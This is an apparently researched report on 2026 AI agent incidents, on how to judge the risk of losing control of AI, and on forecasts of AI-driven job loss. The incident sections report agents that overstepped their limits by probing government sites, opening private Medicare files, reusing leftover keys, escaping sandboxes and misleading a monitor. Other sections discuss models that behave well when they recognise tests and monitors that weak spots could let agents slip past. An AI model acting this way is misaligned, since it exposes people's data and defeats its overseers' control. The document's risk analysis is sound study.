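*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that went beyond their instructions while looking up information on American government websites that summer. One case involved access keys for Department of Education data, though the agents collected only public information. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The evaluation organisation Transluce also reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

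In Australia, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files at Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. This is more serious than collecting public data because people can be harmed when someone sees their private records, even if nobody changes them. But opening a file doesn't by itself give an agent lasting power over the organization that keeps it.

### Who was in control

The four questions about control from the previous section have similar answers in the three sets of tests.

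| | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided to use the agents? | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
| Whose goal did they serve? | OpenAI's, by means it had forbidden | Anthropic's, but against real targets | AISI's, by means it hadn't foreseen |
| Who could stop them? | OpenAI, once it noticed | Anthropic, but it noticed only after the runs had ended | AISI, within an hour of the alert |
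| Who held what they gained? | The agents, until the two companies shut them out | The agents, while their runs lasted | The agents briefly held fake accounts, which AISI and the website later removed |

The Medicare agent was also pursuing a task rather than power, as far as anyone has shown, and gained a look at some files.

These cases show that agents can exceed their authority, work together without permission and harm people who never agreed to the test. OpenAI lost control, in the broad sense of the term, of about 1,200 agents for several days. The loss affected parts of a few companies' systems.

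No agent kept power against its developer's will. The agents ran on computers that the developers controlled, and the attack on Hugging Face faded when the main coordinators stopped running, so the cases don't show that an AI system can keep running without the people who run it. But switching off an agent doesn't always undo what it did. When agents took over part of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, some of them used digital keys that earlier agents had left behind.

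### Early warnings or failures of testing?

One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and perhaps the last one people will get. The best argument for this view is that developers train agents by rewarding results, which often means rewarding agents that break rules to get them. More capable agents would then be better at breaking rules and harder to catch. People already struggle to oversee agents. METR needed AI to read the evidence, and when Anthropic tested a new monitoring system on the Mythos 5 case, the model's claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor as well.

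The best argument that these were failures of testing is that the organisations told agents to hack, removed the safeguards and failed to contain the agents. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents together. It found that the tendency to break into outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software its customers use. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. An employer who uses AI to answer emails wouldn't deliberately create these conditions.

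Better containment would probably have prevented most of the harm, so the second argument is right about the accidents. It explains the agents' behaviour less well. The agent that tried to get round OpenAI's restrictions in May was filling in a spreadsheet, and impossible tasks, such as refunding an order that nobody can find, are common in offices. Even if misbehaviour is a hundred times rarer in ordinary use than in tests, there may still be many incidents. If 10% of agents misbehaved in tests and 0.1% did in ordinary use, 1,000 out of every million in use would misbehave.

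Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This is hard to believe of AISI, which sells no AI and published its own mistakes.

### The pauses, and what has happened since

The companies were still able to stop their systems. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. OpenAI paused development after the Hugging Face attack and again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Late that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

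Pausing training and holding back a product are expensive, so these decisions are good evidence that people were in charge. But they show only that a company can stop a system once it notices a problem and decides to act. OpenAI had noticed problems in May and June but let the agents continue.

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Before that, it set teams of agents to attack its new defences. The agents escaped from their closed environments and reached the internet, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. It said it had found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents' activity from its monitors.

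METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It kept developing the Astra series, and before the end of the year Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on office work.

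## Judging the near-term risk of losing control

In every known incident of 2026, people eventually regained control of the agents. That is reassuring, but no AI system has ever escaped control for good, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a probability for the next few years. People judging the risk therefore usually break it into steps and estimate how likely each one is.

### Carlsmith's estimate

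The best-known attempt to judge this risk is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity permanently by 2070. The systems he considered make and carry out plans, understand how power would help those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. He set out six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

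| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power against people's wishes but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
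| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith expected people to respond to early failures. Even after a trillion dollars of damage, which he compared to about six Hurricane Katrinas, he thought people would more likely than not avoid permanently losing power to AI.

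In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Being certain of the first premise would have raised the product of the six probabilities only to about 8%, so he had probably also become more worried about another premise or about dangers the premises leave out. By late 2025 he put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits (Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). This is a separate estimate, with no 2070 deadline and no tie to the six premises.

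### Why such products mislead

Multiplying the six probabilities is correct if people estimate each one assuming that the earlier premises are true. But people find it hard to imagine that those premises are true, and may give each premise roughly the probability it would have on its own. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI. Three things have to go wrong, and each has a 20% chance in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one. Each then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The true chance that all three go wrong is 26%, because they tend to go wrong together in a careless world.

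The number of premises also affects the estimate. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% can reach at most 26% with six premises and 7% with twelve, even if the twelve just divide the same argument more finely. Carlsmith tried to check for this by restating his argument in three premises, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check because he was already used to his original numbers.

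The product also leaves out other paths to the same outcome. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity even without strong incentives, or a system that lacks one of Carlsmith's three properties might still seek power. He therefore calls his figure a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a reader objects to Carlsmith's whole framing. Carlsmith asks what has to happen for a catastrophe, so every added step makes catastrophe look less likely. One could instead ask what has to happen for humanity to become safe. If safety takes six achievements, each with a 95% chance, the chance of achieving all six is only 74%, so the same kind of multiplication makes the danger look larger.

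Other biases could make Carlsmith's estimate too high. He says that specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that the people he talks to most about AI are mostly worried about it. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so the 5% is best read as one careful person's opinion. His list of premises is more useful than the number because it shows what evidence to look for.

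### Four conditions for the next few years

Most of the risk of losing control by 2070 may come in the years after much more capable systems arrive, so it can't be divided evenly by year. The risk through the end of 2031 is easier to judge by checking four conditions that a lasting loss of control would require. AI systems would have to be able to keep people from regaining control, tend to use that ability against their operators, and have access to computers, money or people. People would also have to fail to notice or stop them in time.

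Suppose a reader gives these conditions chances of 30%, 30%, 60% and 20% by 2031, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying them gives about a 1% chance that all four hold. If she raises them to 50%, 50%, 80% and 40%, the result is 8%. Neither set of numbers is obviously unreasonable, so the result is not very reliable. But the exercise shows her which condition she is relying on for safety.

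The conditions are also linked, because a more capable system can hide its intentions better, find more ways to gain access, and make itself harder to stop. An improvement in ability can therefore make all four conditions more likely at once.

The first three conditions closely match the factors that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses. The report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable a lasting loss of control. It found experts deeply divided about the future. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

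In August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also described current AI abilities as insufficient to cause a loss of control, while noting growing evidence of the relevant abilities. It cites the February report for this, so the two documents count as one judgement. That judgement predates some of the most capable models of 2026.

### Ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers its first two years of testing leading models, from November 2023. Some tests were simplified versions of the tasks a model would have to do to copy itself onto other computers. Success rates on these tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, partly because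 they struggled to get access to a new computer and keep it. It had no evidence yet of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself.

A model's chance of escaping could be much lower or higher than its 60% success rate on simplified tasks. If an escape took five steps and each had a 60% chance of success, an attempt would succeed only about 8% of the time. But agents can try many times, and 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 81% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that can't rent a server today probably can't tomorrow either, and a failed attempt may alert someone. The risk therefore depends on whether models fail at random or always at the same step. AISI's account suggests that they fail at the same step, at least for the models it had tested.

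Breaking into computers is the ability that has advanced furthest. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical", a threshold in OpenAI's own rules for dangerous abilities. Less than four weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

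OpenAI made this assessment itself. It has some reason to exaggerate, because a powerful model attracts attention and customers. But the rating also obliges OpenAI to add expensive safeguards and invites regulation, so it is more believable than a claim without those consequences. The rating describes what Astra can do when someone equips it for the task, and doesn't show that Astra would attack anyone by choice.

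Tests can also understate what a model can do. A test result shows the minimum, and better software or instructions may get more out of the same model. In its assessment of Opus 5, Anthropic gave weight to weaknesses that had made the model fail some research experiments. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objects that a skilled user would work around these weaknesses, and that no sensible user would let a model sit idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study costing $10,000.

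Even a system that hacks better than any person would face other obstacles. Carlsmith points out that beating the best individual is much easier than beating large organisations that have the best technology, including other AI systems. Any factories or laboratories the system needed would also take time to build and be hard to hide.

The evidence on AI's abilities has become more worrying since *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out. Astra's rating suggests that computer security will protect people less than it used to. But nobody has shown that a model can support itself on stolen or rented computers for months while governments and companies try to remove it.

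### Tendency

A capable system is dangerous in this way only if it acts against the people responsible for it. It might do this to finish a task they gave it, as the agents in the 2026 incidents did, or because it has a goal of its own. Agents that break rules to finish a task can do serious harm but may have no reason to continue once the task is over. A system with a lasting goal would have a reason to keep its power, hide its plans and resist shutdown.

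Developers try to assess both tendencies before they release a model. Anthropic summarises its findings in a rating of "alignment risk", the risk from the model's own behaviour rather than from people who misuse it. It called the overall risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported no new concerning properties compared with Fable 5, which Anthropic had also rated very low. As thezvi notes, Anthropic added that the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" for Opus 5.5, released in September.

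Anthropic had reasons to keep its risk rating at "very low", so its decision to raise it to "low" deserves some weight. But "low" isn't a probability, and outsiders can't tell whether it means twice the risk of "very low" or ten times. The ratings also depend on more than a model's tendency to misbehave. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic took into account its own monitoring, its security controls and the model's limited ability to deceive. A model could therefore become more inclined to misbehave and keep the same rating because the company had improved its monitoring.

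All these ratings are self-assessments by a company that sells the models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review, praises Anthropic's openness but finds that some reassuring conclusions rest on tests that the company's own findings cast doubt on. The review claims that Anthropic was more confident than its methods justified, not that the model was unsafe.

OpenAI also tests its models' alignment. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it noted in the model's documentation that it had updated some of these tests, and added Astra's results on the new versions (OpenAI (2026)). If a later model does better on the new tests than Astra did on the old ones, that may not mean it is safer.

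Models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and this is the main difficulty in judging the risk. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 opportunities when it thinks nobody is checking. If it never recognised a test, evaluators would expect about three cases in 3,000 tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 300 are informative, and evaluators would expect 0.3 cases. They would probably see none and conclude that the model was safe.

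A capable system with goals of its own could also behave well for a long time after release. Carlsmith argues that it might wait until open defiance was worth the risk, for example because other systems had already caused disorder. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about very capable systems than about today's. The agents in the 2026 incidents left long written records of what they were doing, which doesn't suggest patient, well-hidden plans.

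### Access and who controls it

Companies decide how much their models can access. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 heavily inside the company to write code and generate data, so the model worked on systems that Anthropic depends on. This gives AI more opportunity to escape human control than a chat window would, and competition encourages other companies to do the same.

OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a model rated Critical, both during development and before release. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most powerful hacking tools but released a restricted version widely two days after confirming the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly released. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards are meant to stop criminals from misusing Astra and the model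 from taking unauthorised actions.

OpenAI writes these rules, tests the model against them and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic does the same under its own policy. Outside organisations check some of this work, but mostly with access that the companies choose to give them. A company can also change its rules. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic at the time, gave this as a reason not to rely on voluntary policies, even when a company follows its own procedure for changing them.

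These commitments still have some value, because a published threshold makes it embarrassing for a company to ignore its own test results. OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed such a threshold. But a promise covers only the company that makes it. If ten companies each have a 98% chance of handling a dangerous model properly, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them won't.

### Noticing and stopping

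Once the other three conditions hold, people can prevent a lasting loss of control only if they notice the problem while they can still fix it. OpenAI's new safeguards for Astra monitor for suspicious actions and interrupt them. In ChatGPT or the company's coding tool, a user may have to review a flagged action. A task that runs through another company's software stops. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

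False alarms are a serious problem because dangerous tasks are rare. Suppose AI agents do a million tasks a day, ten of them are dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangerous tasks but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 alarms a day, and about ten would be real. Reviewers who see a thousand false alarms for each real one may start approving everything. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the dangerous tasks.

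Frightening incidents can also make governments and companies more careful. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that people have avoided human cloning largely for ethical reasons. But decades of clear warnings about climate change haven't produced an adequate response. He thinks correction is most likely to fail if AI improves too quickly for people to learn from each failure, or if safe systems are so much more expensive or less useful that careful companies fall behind careless ones.

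People were often late to notice the 2026 incidents, but the agents weren't trying to survive. If a system had already copied itself elsewhere, people would have much less time for mistakes.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI could improve too quickly for people to keep up if it took over more of the work of improving AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies when this would lead to a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stayed the same. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because new ideas might become harder to find just as quickly.

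In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and that research produces better algorithms. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, and that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. For this loop to sustain itself, the extra 0.065 points must therefore add at least 1% to research effort, or about 15% for each full point.

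Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was unclear. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

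The 9% is probably too high as an average. Staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on their work. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 10% in total, and the other eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain, each recent point would be worth over 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In self-assessments, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, and Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made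 better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

Several bottlenecks could stop the loop even if the gain per point passed 15%. AI might propose far more experiments than companies have the computing power to run. Some better algorithms help only very large models, so they would help little until companies built more data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI might also speed up work that computers can check easily, such as software and mathematics, while its judgement about which ideas to pursue improved slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

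Even a narrow acceleration could lead to more incidents, because AI that gets better at software also gets better at hacking, but it probably wouldn't be enough for a lasting takeover.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that AI progress can be rapid without self-improvement being self-sustaining, for example because companies are spending more. Self-improvement can also become self-sustaining before anyone sees progress accelerate, which means the speed of progress alone doesn't show whether this has happened. Companies that share improvements could reach this point together even if none of them would alone, so no company can rule it out by measuring only its own research.

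### Signs that should change an estimate

A warning sign should raise an estimate of the risk only if it is more likely in a world heading for a lasting loss of control than in one that isn't. If a reader starts at 2% and sees a sign that is four times as likely in the dangerous world, her estimate should rise to about 7.5%. If the sign is equally likely in both worlds, her estimate shouldn't change, however frightening the sign is.

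By this standard, a higher score on office tasks should change an estimate very little, because developers will keep improving their models in both worlds. These events would be good reasons to raise it:

- An agent keeps running on outside computers for weeks after its developer has tried to stop it.
- AISI or another independent tester finds that models can get new computers and keep access to them under realistic conditions.
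- Agents pursue the same hidden goal across unrelated tasks, especially if they behave well whenever they recognise a test.
- Careful measurements, rather than staff surveys, show that each point on the capabilities index adds more than 15% to research effort.
- A company releases a model although its own rules call for safeguards that it doesn't have.

An estimate of the near-term risk should fall if independent investigators with full access search the companies' records and find that agents are breaking fewer rules as they become more capable. It should also fall if developers begin to catch unauthorised actions within minutes instead of days, or if the gains from using AI in research level off while models keep improving. A year without reported incidents would be weak evidence if nobody outside the companies could look for them.

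## Forecasts and how earlier ones fared

Nobody can yet check estimates of the risk of losing control of AI, because the dates they cover have not passed. People have been forecasting job losses from new technology for much longer, and some of those forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened.

### The 47% of jobs at risk

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the best-known forecast, Frey and Osborne estimated how easily computers and robots could take over 702 American occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first judged 70 occupations by hand. They then used a statistical model to rate the rest by how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each required. Occupations with 47% of US jobs had an estimated probability of automation above 70%, which they called high risk. They thought employers might be able to automate these jobs within a decade or two.

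The 47% figure was an estimate of the share of jobs that could technically be automated. Osborne and Frey did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, but many readers took the figure to mean that half of all jobs would disappear. In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), Osborne and Frey still described the 47% as jobs "at risk of automation".

Other researchers disputed the number itself. *Behind the headline number* examines the method and advises against relying on the predictions. One problem is that Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, although most occupations include some tasks that are hard to automate. Later estimates that accounted for the tasks in individual jobs put only about 10% of US jobs at high risk.

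*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), an OECD study of 21 countries by Georgieff and Milanez, found that employment grew almost everywhere between 2012 and 2019, by an average of 12% across occupations. It grew by only 6% in high-risk jobs, compared with 18% in low-risk ones. Employment in high-risk jobs was therefore about 10% lower than if it had grown as fast as in low-risk jobs (1.06 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 0.90). The risk ratings helped to predict which jobs would grow slowly, but were a bad guide to whether jobs would disappear.

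Frey and Osborne also misjudged some of the work that AI has since affected most. Their 2013 ratings gave writers and application developers only about a 4% chance of automation, because they expected computers to struggle with creative work. Writing and simple programming were among the first kinds of freelance work to lose demand after ChatGPT's release.

### Other job losses that didn't happen

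In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs were "offshorable", meaning that firms could move the work abroad within a decade or two. When Anthropic introduced its observed exposure measure in March 2026, it noted that most of these jobs were still growing healthily ten years later. Blinder had measured which jobs could be moved, but firms had many reasons to keep them at home, such as the cost of managing people in another time zone.

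Some forecasts were much more extreme. The American Action Forum reports that the investor Kai-Fu Lee repeatedly claimed in the late 2010s that robots would probably take about half of all jobs within a decade, and that the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa thought 80% or 90% was closer. With US unemployment at 4.1% in September 2026, neither forecast will be right. Hinton's prediction about radiologists was also wrong about timing.

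Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, economists at Goldman Sachs, conclude that predictions of a falling need for human labour have "a long history but a poor track record". That record is a good reason to distrust anyone who turns an exposure score directly into a number of lost jobs. It is a weaker reason to rule out large losses from AI, because demand for labour could fall even though it has held up in the past. *Humans could go the way of horses* (Edwards, 2026) cites the economist Wassily Leontief, who raised the possibility in 1983 that people could lose their work as horses had. The number of horses in the United States kept growing long after the first railways and peaked in about 1920, so a forecaster in 1900 who relied on the record would have expected horses to remain in demand.

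### Forecasts that AI progress would be slower

Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament that asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard.

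One surprise doesn't prove that a 2.3% estimate was unreasonable. But in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute concludes from recent test results that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

The errors about jobs are compatible with the errors about tests, since employers don't replace people as soon as a machine passes a test. Forecasts that a job is safe because AI won't be able to do some task for ten years deserve little trust, and so do forecasts that the job will disappear as soon as AI can do that task.

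### Current forecasts about jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The table compares this with later forecasts for the United States. The Goldman Sachs figures come from a June 2026 podcast by the bank and from Infobae's *Goldman Sachs prevé que la IA desplace a uno de cada once* (2026), and the McKinsey figure is from NDTV's *Unemployment May Triple In US*.

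| Forecaster and date | Period | What it measures | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | 1 to 5 years | Half of entry-level office jobs lost, and unemployment of 10% to 20% | This "could" happen, with no probability given |
| Briggs and Dong, Goldman Sachs, August 2025 | About 10 years | 6% to 7% of workers displaced (possible range 3% to 14%) | Firms adopt AI widely |
| Briggs, Goldman Sachs, June and October 2026 | 10 years | About 9% of workers, or 15 million, displaced | AI raises productivity by 15% |
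| Acemoglu, June 2026 | 5 years | A net loss of less than 2% to 4% of jobs | AI products that are easy for employers to adopt remain scarce |
| McKinsey Global Institute, September 2026 | By 2035 | 11 million workers forced into new careers | This "could" happen |
| Acemoglu, October 2026 | 10 years | Unemployment triples | Worst case, if governments and companies do nothing |

Amodei's forecast has already failed on its shortest timeline, since unemployment was still far below 10% a year later. Its longest timeline runs until May 2030. Payroll records so far show an 11% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations, far less than the half he forecast.

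Amodei has also changed his emphasis, suggesting in May 2026 that automating one task might expand the work that people still do, Infobae reports. Altman said the same month that he had expected more entry-level office jobs to be gone by then, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*. Both men sell AI and might benefit from making it sound powerful or from calming people who want to regulate it, so their statements are weak evidence in either direction.

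### Why 9% can be less alarming than 4%

The forecasts in the table measure different things. Suppose 1,000 clerks lose their jobs to AI. Of these, 600 move into newly created jobs, 250 look for work and 150 retire. AI has displaced 1,000 workers, but there are only 400 fewer jobs and 250 more unemployed people.

Goldman's 9% is a count of displaced workers, like the 1,000 clerks. iProUP's *Goldman Sachs estima cuántos trabajadores serán reemplazados por la IA* reports that, in the past, each 1% rise in productivity from new technology raised the share of jobs destroyed by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points over the next two years. Multiplying this by a 15% productivity gain gives 7.5% to 9%, so Goldman's figure is at the top of the range.

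Goldman's earlier estimate of 6% to 7% was lower mainly because it measured how many people would be unemployed at a given time. The new estimate of 9% counts everyone who loses a job at any point, including people who quickly find another. The increase is therefore poor evidence that Goldman has become more pessimistic.

If 15 million people lose their jobs evenly over ten years, that is 1.5 million a year. If each takes six months to find work, about 750,000 are unemployed at any time, which adds less than half a percentage point to the unemployment rate in a labour force of about 170 million. If each takes a year, the increase is about 0.9 points. Briggs likewise expects AI to raise unemployment by less than one point in any year.

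He also expects new jobs to absorb these workers eventually. The US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million, so creating 5% more would make up for the extra 1.5 million lost.

Acemoglu's forecast is for net jobs, like the 400 in the example. A 4% loss would mean more than 6 million fewer jobs in the country after five years. His figure is smaller than Goldman's but arguably more pessimistic, because Goldman expects no permanent net loss.

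Briggs and Acemoglu disagree mostly about job creation. Briggs points out that new kinds of work account for about 85% of American job growth over the last 80 years. Acemoglu replies that no economic law makes job creation match job destruction. He argues that since about 1980 the economy has created too few jobs for people without degrees, and that employment among men in this group has fallen a lot. If the same happened to office workers, the losses would be roughly the limited ones he forecasts.

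NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu* presents Acemoglu's October warning as a worst case over ten years. Tripling the unemployment rate from 4.1% would raise it to about 12%, with around 14 million more people out of work. This sounds much worse than his earlier forecast, but both can be right, because he had already said in June that losses could grow over 10 to 15 years if companies kept investing in AI that replaces workers.

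He seems more worried than he was in 2025. In Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025), he estimated that AI would affect only about 5% of jobs. He reasoned that AI could automate or greatly boost about 20% of the economy, but that most of this would not be profitable. He also expected no occupation to disappear within ten years.

### Job losses may come in a recession

Goldman's estimate of less than one point a year depends on job losses being spread out, but in a note published on 22 October 2026, Briggs himself argued that automation displaces few workers while the economy is healthy and many more during downturns. Infobae reports that this happened in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020.

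A manager whose sales are growing can give her clerks other work when software takes over some of their tasks. When sales fall, she has to cut costs, and the clerks whose work the software can do are obvious candidates for layoffs. She may not hire them back when sales recover.

If half of Goldman's 15 million job losses happened during a two-year recession, AI would displace 3.75 million workers a year. If they took a year to find work, they would add about 2.2 percentage points to the unemployment rate, on top of the recession's own effect. In the other eight years, AI would displace fewer than a million workers a year. The ten-year total would be the same as in the smooth forecast, but unemployment would peak much higher.

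If job losses bunch in recessions, the forecast would also be hard to check. An even 1.5 million a year is 125,000 a month, five times the 25,000 jobs a month that Goldman thought AI was replacing in April 2026. But this gap is weak evidence that Goldman's forecast is too high, because losses in a healthy economy should be low and are a poor guide to losses in the next downturn.

The historical evidence for the argument is fairly thin. Briggs found that technological change raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more when unemployment was already rising, a small difference based on only a few recessions. He also studied 25 occupations that technology had hit hard, including film projectionists, proofreaders and photo-lab workers. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25% in the five years after their decline began. Briggs treats these extreme cases as a likely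 upper limit for AI.

Nobody knows when the next recession will come or whether it will resemble earlier ones. Data-centre construction currently creates almost enough jobs to offset those that AI removes. But Jan Hatzius, who heads Goldman's economics team, expects AI spending to lift the economy most around the end of 2026 and less after that, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). If a collapse in that investment caused the recession, builders would lose work just as office employers were looking for savings. But AI companies short of money might raise their prices, which would make replacing people less attractive.

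### What hundreds of economists agreed on

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), 16 of them were Nobel laureates. Its organisers included Erik Brynjolfsson, whose payroll study appeared earlier, and Anton Korinek, who was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. Nearly 2,000 people had signed it within days.

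The signatories agreed that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They thought this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. In their view, it could displace workers on a large scale and greatly raise living standards. They wanted economists, governments and technology companies to start preparing and to steer AI towards helping people rather than replacing them.

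The statement gives no figure or date for job losses, as Silicon Canals points out. It uses "may" and "could", so almost nothing that happens could prove it wrong. Acemoglu signed it a month after forecasting a net loss of less than 4%, so signing it doesn't mean that someone expects mass unemployment. Tom Cunningham of METR, another organiser, compared the situation to driving in fog.

Axios (2026) attributes the broad agreement partly to the vague wording. The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Acemoglu answered that AI needs redirecting because companies are in effect trying to build machines that displace people from meaningful work. They disagree more about policy than about how many jobs will be lost.

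In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists in June 2026, eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The sample is tiny, but it suggests that economists who agree on the need to prepare can disagree about whether the number of jobs will rise or fall.

### Forecasts that matter for human control

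Carlsmith's estimate gives a probability of losing control permanently, while most other forecasts give dates for abilities that could make control harder, especially the ability to do AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI that programs better than the best human engineers by March 2027. The group's members have generally expected this ability later.

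Forecasts depend heavily on how fast the time horizon grows. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate that it doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR put the strongest models' time horizon at about 16 hours in the spring of 2026. It would have to double six times to reach 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. That would take until the spring of 2028 at four months per doubling, or until late 2029 at seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025.

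These horizons are for 50% success. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% success was about eleven times shorter. If that ratio holds, an employer who needs 80% success would wait about 14 months longer, even at the faster pace. Nobody can be sure that the trend will continue.

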